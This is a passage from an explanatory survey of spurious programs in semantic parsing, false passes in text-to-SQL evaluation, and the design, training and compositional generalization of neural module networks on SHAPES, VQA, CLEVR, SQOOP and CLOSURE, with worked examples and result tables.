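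Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, also ran programs on other data, but without asking people for the answers. For each sentence, they took the programs that gave the right answer on all four pictures and ran them on about 80 pictures that came with similar sentences. They treated the majority result on each picture as correct and discarded any program that matched it on fewer than 80% of the pictures.

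The table below gives average consistency on the two NLVR test sets. Gupta and colleagues started from a 2019 parser by Dasigi and colleagues.

| Parser | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 64.5% |
| Dasigi and colleagues | 62.8% |
| The same, with the new language of Gupta and colleagues | 69.9% |
| New language and shared-phrase reward | 72.5% |
| New language and the larger search of Lee and colleagues | 74.0% |
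| New language, larger search and filtering | 75.2% |

Redesigning the language produced the largest single gain. The shared-phrase reward added 2.6 points, but it no longer helped with the larger search, where consistency was 72.5% with the reward and 74.0% without it. Filtering added 1.2 points in either case. On WikiTableQuestions, it raised test accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.8%.

Lee and colleagues also labelled the programs for 30 training sentences by hand. Almost everything the filter removed was spurious, but it missed 60% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82% of them but produced a worse parser. The researchers suspect that it removed too many correct programs early in training, when the parser was still poor.

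The filter can also favor the wrong programs when they are in the majority. For "There are 2 black blocks", it gave a perfect score to "there are at least two black blocks" and also to "there is an object in a box", which is true of every NLVR picture. The second program could have reached the filter only because the sentence was true of all four pictures paired with it. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the sentence to mean exactly two. But Goldman and colleagues, working on the same dataset, had listed "exactly 2" as a parser's error for "there are 2", with "at least 2" as the correct reading. So for some sentences, researchers disagree about which programs are spurious.

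Another check compares the program with the question's wording. In *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, Cheng and Lapata (2018) trained a second network to reconstruct the question from the logical form, expecting this to be harder when the form is spurious. For "which baseball teams were coached by dave eiland", the original parser's top-ranked form looked up teams in his batting statistics. Adding the second network shifted the ranking towards a form about his coaching jobs. Overall gains were small. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 32.4 to 33.1 on one dataset and from 17.30 to 17.33 on another.

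### Database queries that pass by coincidence

Current text-to-SQL systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To grade a system, researchers usually run its query and an annotator's gold query on one test database and compare the results. A wrong query can therefore pass because of a coincidence in the test data, even if that coincidence played no part in training. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition that employees earn more than 50,000. The query still passes if all the relevant employees in the test data earn more than that.

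*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such coincidences affect scores. The tool searches for a small database on which the generated query and the gold query give different results. For example, a database with a single row whose id is 2 distinguishes a query that selects ids above 1 from one that selects ids above 2. On BIRD, a widely used benchmark, the accuracy of ten leading systems was 11.3% to 14.2% lower under this test than under the official one.

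That range measures disagreement with the gold query, and when the two queries disagreed, the gold query was often the wrong one. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold and generated queries both return 28 August 1989 on the test database. But the gold query should exclude two codes for results that aren't abnormal, and the annotator wrote a condition that excludes only one. All ten systems produced queries that disagree with this gold query on some database. Another question asks how many male patients tested in certain years met some further conditions. The gold query counts examinations and the generated one counts patients, and Klopfenstein and colleagues judge that either could be right.

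*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) gives a more direct rate, based on a manual check for flawed queries. The queries were written in an extended SQL in which a language model carries out some operations. Comparing results let through 9.1% of the flawed queries on one database system and 66.7% on another. These figures would fit one flawed query in 11 and two in three, so the samples may have been tiny. One flawed query left out the instruction to remove duplicates, and it passed because the test database contained no duplicates.

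## How is a neural module network built and trained?

In a semantic parser, people write the operations, and training determines how to combine them. The first neural module networks instead used an existing grammatical parser to set the layout of the modules beforehand, so training determined only what each module computed.

Andreas and colleagues began by observing that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?" A module network can use the same "dog" module for both questions about the dog, and the same "where" module for both questions about location. Andreas's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Language* (2018), describes the general intuition that the structure of the language describing a task reflects the structure of the system needed to perform it.

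### The five types of module

Before any module runs, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position. For photographs, Andreas and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. The modules work with these image features, attention maps, and labels, which are probabilities for the possible answers.

| Module | Input | Output | What it computes | Intended behaviour |
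|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention map | compares the features at each position with a weight vector | attend[dog] marks the dogs |
| re-attend | attention map | attention map | passes the map through two fully connected layers | re-attend[above] moves the marked region upwards |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | stacks the maps and applies a convolution | combine[and] keeps what both maps mark |
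| classify | image and attention map | label | averages the image features, weighted by the map, and applies a fully connected layer | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
| measure | attention map | label | passes the map through two fully connected layers | measure[is] reports whether the map marks anything |

In a fully connected layer, every output can depend on every input. A convolution instead repeats the same small calculation at every position.

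These module names come from the 2015 preprint. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) renamed attend, re-attend and classify to "find", "transform" and "describe" in the conference version, *Neural Module Networks*.

The word in square brackets selects a particular set of weights. For example, attend[dog] and attend[cat] carry out the same kind of calculation with different weight vectors. If xᵢ is the feature vector at position i, the value of the map there is essentially:

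hᵢ = w_dog · xᵢ

Suppose there are only two features and w_dog is (2, −1). A position with features (0.9, 0.2) gets a value of 1.6, and one with features (0.1, 0.8) gets −0.6. The values don't have to add up to 1, which matters for counting. If they did, a map of two dogs would have the same total as a map of one.

The module types limit what information each step can use. Only attend and classify receive the image, so measure[is] has to answer from the map alone. Classify receives only an average of the image features, weighted by the map, so a map that marks the wrong region gives it the wrong features. This encourages the network to mark regions that help with the answer. *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering*, a student explainer, suggests that it also encourages the network to use its maps as intended, to select relevant objects and mask everything else, but the regions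 that help need not contain the object in the module's name.

### From a question to a layout

The Stanford Parser, an existing tool, lists the grammatical relations between the words of a question. The system keeps only the relations connected to the question word or the linking verb, and drops small words such as "the". "Is there a circle next to a square?" becomes:

is(circle, next-to(square))

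Fixed rules then assign a module type to each word according to its place in this expression. A word with nothing inside its brackets, such as "circle", becomes an attend module. A word in the middle becomes re-attend if it has one input, and combine if it has two. The outermost word becomes measure for yes-or-no and counting questions, and classify for others. The result is:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[circle], re-attend[next-to](attend[square])))

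The image plays no part in this, so the same question always produces the same layout.

Much of a longer question can disappear along the way. These examples come from the preprint:

| Question | Layout | System's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the color of the horse? | classify[color](attend[horse]) | brown | brown |
| What is stuffed with toothbrushes wrapped in plastic? | classify[what](attend[stuff]) | container | cup |
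| Where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay? | classify[where](attend[watch]) | pen | barn |
| Is a red shape blue? | measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], attend[blue])) | yes | no |

The layout for the question about the tabby cat leaves out the cat, the horse and the hay. Even if both of its modules worked well, it would explain how to answer a much vaguer question.

Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the training set by hand and judged that the parser had analysed 80–90% of the questions about simple properties correctly. In more complicated questions, it often picked up irrelevant words. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), when the useful words were "people" and "work". In *Neural Modular Networks*, a Berkeley lecture on the preprint, Gonzalez calls this translation "probably the more brittle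 part of the work". A follow-up system learned to choose among several candidate layouts.

With a fixed layout, training cannot correct a bad parse and can only adjust the modules so that the bad layout gives better answers. For example, if attend[watch] has to help name the place where a cat is watching a horse, training rewards the module for marking whatever reveals the place.

### Running a layout

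The images in SHAPES, the dataset of simple coloured shapes, are three-by-three grids. Suppose one has a red square in the top left cell, a blue circle directly below it, and a green triangle in the bottom right cell. The question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" and its layout is:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

If every module does what its name suggests, the network runs like this:

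| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| attend[circle] | image | map with a high value in the middle left cell |
| re-attend[above] | the map of the circle | map with a high value in the top left cell |
| attend[red] | image | map with a high value in the top left cell |
| combine[and] | the maps from re-attend[above] and attend[red] | map with a high value in the top left cell |
| measure[is] | the combined map | "yes" |

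If the red square and the green triangle changed places, attend[red] would mark the bottom right cell instead. The two maps going into combine[and] would then share no marked cell, so its output would be low everywhere and measure[is] would return "no".

"Is a red shape blue?" should work in much the same way. No shape is both red and blue, so combine[and] should return a map with nothing marked. But in the example above, the system answered "yes". The layout expresses the question correctly, so the error must have come later, but the layout doesn't show where. Perhaps attend[blue] marked a red shape, or combine[and] kept regions that only one map had marked. Someone would have to look at the maps to find out.

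### Training on answers

The last module in every layout returns a probability for each possible answer, so the whole assembled network does too. Let v be the image, x the question, z(x) its layout, y the right answer, and θ the weights of all the modules. Training looks for the weights that maximize:

Σ log p(y | v, z(x); θ), summing over the training examples

Suppose the right answer to the question about the red shape is "yes", and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each weight in the five modules would affect that probability. The training algorithm then adjusts all the modules together to raise it. The training objective has no term for the attention maps, so a map can affect training only through its effect on the answer.

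This is why Andreas and colleagues call the modules' labels a notational convenience. For example, nothing makes combine[and] compute an intersection instead of a union. Replacing "cat" with "word 17" in every layout would leave the modules' training exactly the same. The follow-up paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), makes a similar point in a footnote contrasting its modules with the operators of formal semantics: "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown".

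The developers expected modules to learn the right behaviour because different questions share them. In a talk also called *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of "Is there a red shape above a circle?" and "What color is the shape right of a circle?" Both layouts contain the same "circle" module with the same weights. Its map has to help find what is above a circle in the first layout and what is to the right of a circle in the second. Marking the circles is an obvious way to do both. Andreas and colleagues summarise this by saying that context alone drives the modules to specialise.

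A module's name is most likely to describe what the module does when it appears in many different layouts that all need the same thing from it. SHAPES comes close to this, because its questions combine a small vocabulary in many ways. This is harder to achieve with photographs. The preprint's opening example is "Where is the dog?", with the answer "couch". To answer it, classify[where] needs features of the couch, so a map that marks the couch could work better than one that marks only the dog. "What color is the dog?" needs the dog itself. Both questions train the same attend[dog] module, which may end up marking some of the dog and some of the couch. The weights for words that appear in only a few questions also get little training. Because word frequencies are uneven, Andreas and colleagues used AdaDelta, an algorithm that adapts the size of the updates separately for each weight.

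Designers can also fix a module's behaviour in advance. In the follow-up system, "and" multiplies its two maps position by position, so values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. This module has no weights, so it cannot learn to compute a union. The new "lookup" module puts all its attention on an entry that a known rule links to the word, such as a matching name in a database. These two modules have fixed meanings, like the operators of a semantic parser. The modules for finding, relating and describing things still learned their behaviour from answers.

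### Results on simple shapes

SHAPES questions mention two to four attributes, shapes or relations. Andreas and colleagues compared their system with VIS+LSTM, a monolithic design that feeds the image and the question into a recurrent network. This table from the preprint gives accuracy by the number of modules in the layout:

| Modules in the layout | Always guessing the majority answer | VIS+LSTM | Module network | Module network trained without six-module questions |
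|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| All questions | 63.0% | 65.3% | 90.6% | 90.8% |

On questions that needed five or six modules, the monolithic network did no better than guessing. Overall, the module network scored 25.3 points higher than the monolithic one. In their talk, the developers also report that a network with attention but no layout, based on work by Yang and colleagues, scored 76.5%, so attention alone, rather than the layout, might explain 11 of the 25.3 points.

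The last column of the table tests whether the modules still work in layouts longer than any in training. Without six-module questions in its training data, the network answered 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 85.2% when it had trained on them. (The 97.7% for four-module questions may be a misprint. The other columns imply that these questions made up about 30% of the test, which would put the overall score at about 92% or higher instead of 90.8%.)

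This is the best evidence in the preprint that the modules had learned reusable functions. If each had adapted only to the layouts in training, accuracy should have dropped when the parser connected them in new ways. But it doesn't establish that the functions matched their names. For example, every attend module could give low values to the named objects and high values to everything else, as long as later modules used the low values to find the objects. Such a network could still handle longer questions, but anyone who assumed that high values marked the named objects would misread its maps.

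### Results on photographs and the question encoder

For the photographs in the VQA dataset, Andreas and colleagues added a question encoder, a recurrent network that reads the whole question but not the image. It produces its own probabilities for the answers, and the system combines them with those from the modules.

One reason for adding it was that the parser discards grammar that can affect the answer. "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become what(fly), but the expected answers are "kite" and "kites". The other reason was to allow sensible guesses when the image is poor.

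The preprint reports these scores on the development portion of the test set:

| Type of question | Recurrent network with the question only | VIS+LSTM | Modules alone | Modules and question encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.2% | 78.9% | 69.4% | 77.7% |
| Number | 35.7% | 35.2% | 30.7% | 37.2% |
| Other | 26.6% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 39.3% |
| All questions | 48.8% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 54.8% |

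Even with access to the photograph, the modules alone did worse on every type of question than a network that never received it. One reason is that the answers to many VQA questions are easy to guess. Pandhre and Sodhani (2017), in *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering*, note that "yes" was the right answer to as many as 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a...". Another reason is that the modules received only the parts of the question that the parser kept.

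The question encoder is therefore a bypass around the layout. The preprint combines the two sets of probabilities with a geometric average, whose weights vary with the question and the image. With equal weights, the combined probability of an answer y is:

p(y) ∝ √(p_modules(y) × p_encoder(y))

Suppose the question is "What color is the bear?" and the photograph is dark. The layout is classify[color](attend[bear]). Its modules give "green" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.4, while the encoder gives "green" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. After rescaling, the combined probabilities are about 0.29 for "green" and 0.71 for "brown", so the system answers "brown". Someone who read the layout as an explanation would conclude that the system had found the bear and identified its colour, but the modules alone would have answered "green".

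The modules still contributed a lot to some answers. On the "other" questions, which include those about objects and colours, the combined system scored 12.7 points higher than the question-only network. Almost all of that gain must have come through the modules, because the encoder receives no image and, outside the modules, the image only helps set the weights of the average. On yes-or-no questions, the combined system did slightly worse than the question-only network. Andreas and colleagues attribute this to overfitting (learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones) and suggest redesigning the measure module.

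These averages do not show how much the modules contributed to any particular answer. Subtracting one column of the table from another does not show this either, because the developers trained the modules and the encoder jointly. When the encoder already predicts many answers correctly, the modules only need to correct its wrong predictions. The modules in the combined system may therefore have learned something different from the modules that scored 42.7% alone.

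### The conference version

All the VQA scores in the table come from the 2015 preprint, and the conference version differs in ways that matter here. Pandhre and Sodhani list its accuracy as 58.6%. That system used image features from a network with further training on writing captions, so the 12-point gap between the preprint's combined system and its modules alone may not apply to it. (The preprint's text remained in circulation. The copy that Gonzalez reproduces still has the old title and is dated July 2017.)

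The conference version also combines the modules and the encoder differently. According to Feng's course slides, *Neural Module Networks*, the system adds the encoder's output, number by number, to the last module's output, then passes the sum through a further layer to get the probabilities of the answers. This design makes the bypass harder to detect. In the preprint's design, an engineer could compare the modules' preferred answer with the encoder's and notice when they disagreed. The conference version merges the two outputs before either has been turned into an answer, so there are no separate answers to compare.

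The benefit of the layout on photographs also looks small when the system is compared with others of the time. Pandhre and Sodhani list 58.7% for Yang and colleagues' stacked attention network, which processes the image in two rounds and uses the same steps for every question. In their talk, Andreas and colleagues report a narrow lead for their own system, 59.4% to 58.9%. On SHAPES, they had reported a 14-point gap between the two approaches. Most questions about photographs were simple enough for a layout with one or two steps, so the structure could add little.

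### Evidence that the modules did their jobs

Andreas and colleagues based their conclusion that training had given each module its proper role on a high score on SHAPES and an inspection of examples. They did not measure how often a module's output matched its name.

This was a reasonable conclusion for SHAPES, because the images are simple, the questions share modules heavily, and the network handled longer layouts than it had trained on. The evidence was much weaker for photographs, where the modules scored poorly on their own and the question encoder could supply many of the answers. The preprint's list of mistakes includes plausible answers unrelated to the image, such as placing a horse in a pen when it was in a barn.

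The developers also had plans that depended on the modules doing what their names said. They suggested that users of an image database could skip the parser and connect trained modules themselves, with queries such as this one:

IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))

If attend[cat] had learned to mark couches because cats often lie on them, it might still help answer many ordinary questions about cats. In this query, it would return pictures of empty couches. A few well-chosen examples could easily fail to reveal this error. Finding it would require comparing the module's maps with the actual positions of cats in many images. Subramanian and colleagues ran this kind of test on a later module network in 2020.

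## Can a network learn its own layout and still be compositional?

The parser behind the first module networks handled long questions poorly. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) ran the parsing code of Andreas and colleagues on questions from CLEVR, the dataset of rendered scenes. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" it produced layout fragments for "purple" and "big" but none for the cylinder. For "The tiny cube has what color?" it failed and returned its default layout, "what thing".

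In 2017 and 2018, three systems replaced the parser with a network that learns to produce the layout. This makes training harder because the system must learn which modules to use and how to connect them, as well as what each module computes, and the answers may be its only training signal.

A network is compositional if its parts keep the same function when they are connected in new ways. The usual test is systematic generalization, which means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

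### Imitation followed by search

*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) introduced End-to-End Module Networks. One recurrent network encodes the question, and a second writes the layout one module at a time, placing each module after the modules that supply its inputs. The question "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" might get the layout count(relocate(find())), written as "find, relocate, count". For each module, the second network also computes weights over the words of the question, and the weighted average of the word vectors becomes an input to that module. In this example, the input to "find" might come mostly from "matte ball", and the input to "relocate" mostly from "size". The system can therefore use a single "find" module for every word, whereas the 2015 system had separate module parameters for "dog" and "cat".

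The choice of a module is discrete, so backpropagation cannot calculate how a slightly different layout would have changed the answer. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this part. Let p(l | q) be the probability of layout l for question q, and let L(l) be the loss, which is large when the modules in that layout give the right answer a low probability. Training reduces the expected loss, whose gradient is:

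E[ L(l) ∇log p(l | q) + ∇L(l) ]

The second term is ordinary backpropagation through the modules. The first changes the probabilities of the layouts. In practice, the system samples one layout and subtracts a running average of recent losses from that layout's loss, L(l). If the average is 0.7 and the sampled layout has a loss of 0.2, the difference is −0.5, and training makes that layout more probable. A loss of 1.2 would make it less probable.

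This signal is weak at the start, because even a good layout gives bad answers while its modules are untrained. Hu and colleagues therefore began with expert layouts, which people or a rule-based parser supply. For CLEVR, they used hand-written rules to convert each question's annotated program into a layout. The network first learned to imitate the expert layouts while the modules trained on the answers. Then they removed the expert layouts and used reinforcement learning to search for better ones.

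Imitation alone gave 78.9% accuracy on CLEVR, and the search raised this to 83.7%. A network that searched from the start, without an expert, scored 69.0%. It did worst on questions asking whether two objects have the same size, colour, material or shape, scoring 49–54%, about the same as guessing. The network that began with imitation scored 83–93% on these. A comparison needs two attention maps, so its layout has to branch, and the search may not have found layouts that did. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network without an expert scored 72–85% on comparisons of two counts, which also need two maps.

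On the much simpler SHAPES questions, searching without an expert worked well, with 96.2% accuracy compared with 100% after imitation.

The search also improved on some of the expert's layouts, raising accuracy on comparing colours from 52.5% after imitation to 82.8%. In one example, it added a "filter" module that removed attention from an area containing no object before the final comparison. The expert's layout was a reasonable breakdown of the question, but it didn't suit what these modules had learned. A layout improved by training may therefore contain steps that compensate for faults in the modules and have nothing to do with the question's meaning.

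### Generic modules

Johnson and colleagues split their system into a program generator, which turns the question into a program, and an execution engine, which assembles the modules and runs them. The generator is again a pair of recurrent networks, and the system differs mainly in its modules.

Hu and colleagues designed each module for its task. Their "and" module takes the smaller of two values at each position. Johnson and colleagues used one generic design for all modules with one input and another for all those with two, so before training, only the name distinguishes "union" from "intersect". Each module outputs 128 numbers for each position in a 14-by-14 grid, or 25,088 in all, whereas an attention map of the same size has 196. This design makes new modules easy to add, but a reader can no longer view a module's output as a picture of the regions it selected, and the modules can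 pass along much more information beyond what their names describe.

When Johnson and colleagues trained the system with all 700,000 annotated programs, it answered 96.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 73.2% for the best monolithic network they tested. To use far fewer programs, they trained the generator on a small set, then the modules on the generator's output for all the questions, and finally both together with reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. Since CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, the generator could not simply have memorised them.

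Training still required some annotated programs. Johnson and colleagues explain that without them, the generator must write the right program before the functions have any meaning, and the modules must learn their functions from programs that may not match the question.

The generator also failed on questions longer than those in its training data. After training on short questions only, the system scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, below the 64.3% of the best monolithic network. The programs included the right objects but were too short. One question asked how many large rubber objects were either in front of the large grey object or in front of the large rubber sphere. For the second condition, the program left out "in front of" and counted large rubber spheres.

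On SHAPES, by contrast, the 2015 system had answered questions with longer layouts than any in training, but a parser had supplied those layouts. To test whether the generator was the problem, Johnson and colleagues froze the modules and trained only the generator on answers to questions of all lengths. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, so the modules could answer many more of them than the generator's earlier programs had allowed.

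### Soft layouts and a stack

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) replaces the discrete choice of module with a weighted average. Its system, Stack-NMN, runs every module at every step and averages the results. A controller network sets the modules' weights, which add up to 1 at each step. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer, so backpropagation can train the controller and the modules together, without reinforcement learning or expert layouts.

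The modules exchange attention maps through a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. The stack has L places holding the maps A₁ to A_L, and a pointer p, which is 1 at the top place and 0 elsewhere. To push a new map z, the system moves the pointer up one place and then updates every place i:

Aᵢ := Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + z pᵢ

Where the pointer is 0, the old map stays. Where it is 1, z replaces it. To pop a map, the system reads the top place and then moves the pointer down:

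z := Σ Aᵢ pᵢ

Suppose the question is "Is the red cube the same size as the thing left of the blue ball?" A suitable layout is Compare(Find, Transform(Find)), and it would run like this:

| Step | Module | Pops | Pushes | Maps then on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find, with "red cube" | nothing | map of the cube | cube |
| 2 | Find, with "blue ball" | nothing | map of the ball | cube, ball |
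| 3 | Transform, with "left" | ball | map of the thing to its left | cube, thing |
| 4 | Compare, with "size" | thing, cube | nothing (it gives the answer) | none |

Hu and colleagues chose a stack to make the modules behave like functions in a computer program, which pass one another only arguments and results.

The table shows a run in which one module has all the weight at each step. In general, each module m runs on its own copy of the stack, and the system then averages the copies using the weights wₘ:

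A(t+1) = Σ wₘ Aₘ(t)
p(t+1) = softmax(Σ wₘ pₘ(t))

The softmax function sharpens the averaged pointer to keep it close to a single place. Suppose "Find" has a weight of 0.8 and "Scene", which also pushes a map, has a weight of 0.2. If "Find" gives a region a value of 0.9 and "Scene" gives it 0.2, the new map gives it the weighted average, 0.76, which neither module produced.

This table gives the accuracy of the three systems on CLEVR:

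| System | With expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Module Networks | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Program generator and execution engine | 96.9% | did not converge |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

The differences within each row are more informative than those between rows, because End-to-End Module Networks took their image features from an older and weaker recognition network. Stack-NMN lost only 3.5 points without expert layouts. On the photographs of VQA v2, its accuracy was almost the same with expert layouts (64.0%) as without them (64.1%).

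High accuracy on CLEVR doesn't require named modules. MAC, a network of identical, unnamed steps, scored 98.9% without layouts.

### Learning structure from a list of objects

Gupta and Lewis (2018), in *Neural Compositional Denotational Semantics for Question Answering*, also learned layouts from answers alone. For every stretch of words in a question, their system considers all the ways of building it from two shorter stretches. It scores each way and averages the resulting denotations, weighted by score. The denotation of the whole question is the answer. Because the system doesn't sample layouts, training cannot miss a good one by chance.

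It answered 99.9% of the short test questions correctly and 84.6% of questions longer than any in training, where the ordinary networks scored between 41% and 54%. With structures from an outside parser, the same modules scored only 90.8% and 78.8% on the same two tests. So a network can learn its own layouts and still generalize to longer questions.

Gupta and Lewis made this task easier in several ways. The system received a list of the objects with their properties and relations, so it didn't have to recognise anything in an image. Each module accepted only certain types of input, such as a set of objects or a truth value, which ruled out many structures. Training also began with simple questions. Even so, most of the remaining errors came from wrong structures. For example, in "Are four red spheres beneath a metallic thing small?", the system grouped the words "metallic thing small" together.

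### A test of structure with letters and digits

CLEVR accuracy mostly measures performance on questions like those in training. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built the SQOOP dataset to test which networks could handle new combinations. Each image shows five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "A left of B". With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

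The difficulty depends on how many partners each character has in training. In the hardest version, every first character has only one partner. If A's partner is B, the training questions cover A and B in all four relations, but none puts A first with any other character. The network trains on 144 questions, with about 7,000 images for each, and is tested on the other 4,896. A person who understood the 144 questions could easily answer the rest, but a network can also do well in training by learning A and B as a single unit.

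Both characters in the question, A and B, are always in the image. When the answer is "no", the image also contains other characters that are in the right relation to A or to B, so the network can't answer reliably by locating only one of the two.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared several ways of connecting three modules, one for each part of the question:

- In the tree layout, the modules for A and B each receive the image separately, and the module for "left of" receives their two outputs.
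- In the chain layout, the module for A receives the image and passes its output to the module for B, which passes its own output to the module for "left of".
- A third layout is a chain in which every module also receives the image.

The tree made almost no errors on the hardest version. The plain chain did barely better than guessing, even though it learned the task easily when training covered all the questions. Five chain networks trained the same way hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, so their answers to new combinations were close to random. Giving every module the image improved the chain to about the level of the networks without modules.

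The difference probably arises because the tree processes the two characters separately until the last step. In the chain, the module for B always receives input that already depends on A, and in the hardest version it may have been trained with only one A.

Among the networks without modules, MAC had an average error rate of 13.7%, and FiLM, which uses the question to rescale and shift the image features, had one of 34.7%. MAC's results varied widely, and three of its 15 runs had error rates of only about 0.5%. In the successful runs, one of MAC's internal steps focused strongly on the first character and another on the second. These runs learned a similar division of labour without anyone building it in, but most runs did not.

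### When training chooses the layout

In these experiments, the researchers had chosen the tree themselves. They next let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network gives the tree a probability p(tree) and combines the answers from both layouts:

p(yes) = p(tree) × p(yes | tree) + p(chain) × p(yes | chain)

They tried this with the generic "residual" modules of Johnson and colleagues, and with a version of the "find" module from End-to-End Module Networks. The results on the hardest version, averaged over five runs, depended heavily on the starting probability:

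| Modules | p(tree) at the start | p(tree) after training | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When the tree layout had a starting probability of 0.1, training never found it on this version, even though there were only two possible layouts. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that harder datasets have vastly more possible layouts, so a starting probability as high as 0.1 for the right one would be very lucky.

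The arithmetic resembles that of spurious programs. At first both layouts perform at chance, so with p(tree) at 0.1, nine-tenths of the weight in each update goes to making the modules work as a chain. As the modules get better at this, there is less and less to gain in training from trying the tree. A chain can also answer the training questions, so the training data gives no evidence that it is the wrong choice.

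More varied training questions helped only partly. With 18 partners for each character, the networks that started at 0.1 had error rates of 4–5%. Three of the five runs with residual modules switched to the tree layout, but the runs with "find" modules kept the chain.

In the table, the residual networks that started at 0.5 had an error rate of only 1.6%, even though they ended training with almost equal probabilities for the two layouts. Bahdanau and colleagues tested each layout separately and found that the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The chain's errors lowered the networks' confidence but rarely changed the final answer. If p(tree) is 0.56 and the tree gives the right answer a probability of 1, that answer gets a total probability of at least 0.56 whatever the chain returns.

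In these runs, training kept a bad layout alongside the good one, so anyone who judged the layout by the accuracy would wrongly conclude that training had found the right structure. A layout sampled from the learned probabilities would be the chain 44% of the time.

Bahdanau and colleagues also did the reverse, fixing the tree and letting training choose which words each module receives. Each module had a set of weights over the three parts of the question. On the hardest version, this network made 27.2% errors on average. To measure how well the modules had divided up the words, the researchers used:

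κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over k in {1, 2} of α(k, w) / (1 − α(k, R))

Here X and Y are the two characters, R is the relation, and α(k, w) is the weight that module k gives to word w. Suppose the first module has weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for X, Y and R, and the second has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The best score for X is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and the best for Y is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, so κ is the lower of the two, 0.71. κ is 1 if the modules divide X and Y cleanly between them, and 0 if both attend only to X.

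On the hardest version, networks that generalized well had a high κ. With two partners per character, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, but many networks did well with a κ of only about 0.6, and their modules received a mixture of both characters. So success on new combinations doesn't guarantee that each module has a distinct role.

### New connections between modules

SQOOP changes the words in a question but always uses three modules. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests how well modules that worked in training perform when connected to modules they were not connected to before. Its questions take phrases found in CLEVR, such as "the same size as the red block", and use them in ways CLEVR never does, such as joining them to another description with "or". Each of the seven tests has a matching set of ordinary CLEVR questions for comparison.

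The researchers gave the networks the true programs, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the modules. They tested the modules of Johnson and colleagues and a new design, Vector-NMN. This table shows the accuracy on familiar questions and then on new ones for five of the tests:

| New use of a "same as" phrase | Johnson and colleagues' modules | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Joined to another description with "or" | 94.4% → 44.8% | 92.7% → 91.5% |
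| Joined to a position with "and" | 99.0% → 64.9% | 98.1% → 86.3% |
| Inside a description of position | 98.3% → 79.3% | 98.5% → 98.7% |
| In a comparison of two objects | 99.2% → 90.7% | 99.4% → 98.5% |
| With a description of position inside it | 98.3% → 98.1% | 98.5% → 98.5% |

Vector-NMN modules output a single vector for the whole image instead of one for every position. Bahdanau and colleagues had suspected that the older modules' large outputs were the problem. Two other designs that kept the large outputs but borrowed other features of Vector-NMN also fell short, which supports this explanation. A smaller output may give a module fewer ways to rely on details of a particular neighbour. But a single vector also makes the intermediate results harder to inspect, because it doesn't show which regions a module has selected.

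The older modules' poor results are surprising after SQOOP, where similar modules generalized almost perfectly when arranged in a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues leave the reason open. One difference is that SQOOP's modules keep the same arrangement, whereas in CLOSURE the module for "or" has to process the output of a "same size" module for the first time.

Learned program generators also had trouble with the new questions. The 2018 system by Yi and colleagues runs its programs with a hand-written executor, so unfamiliar connections shouldn't affect execution. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 69.5% on the "or" questions and to 33.3% on the "and" questions, because it often wrote the wrong program.

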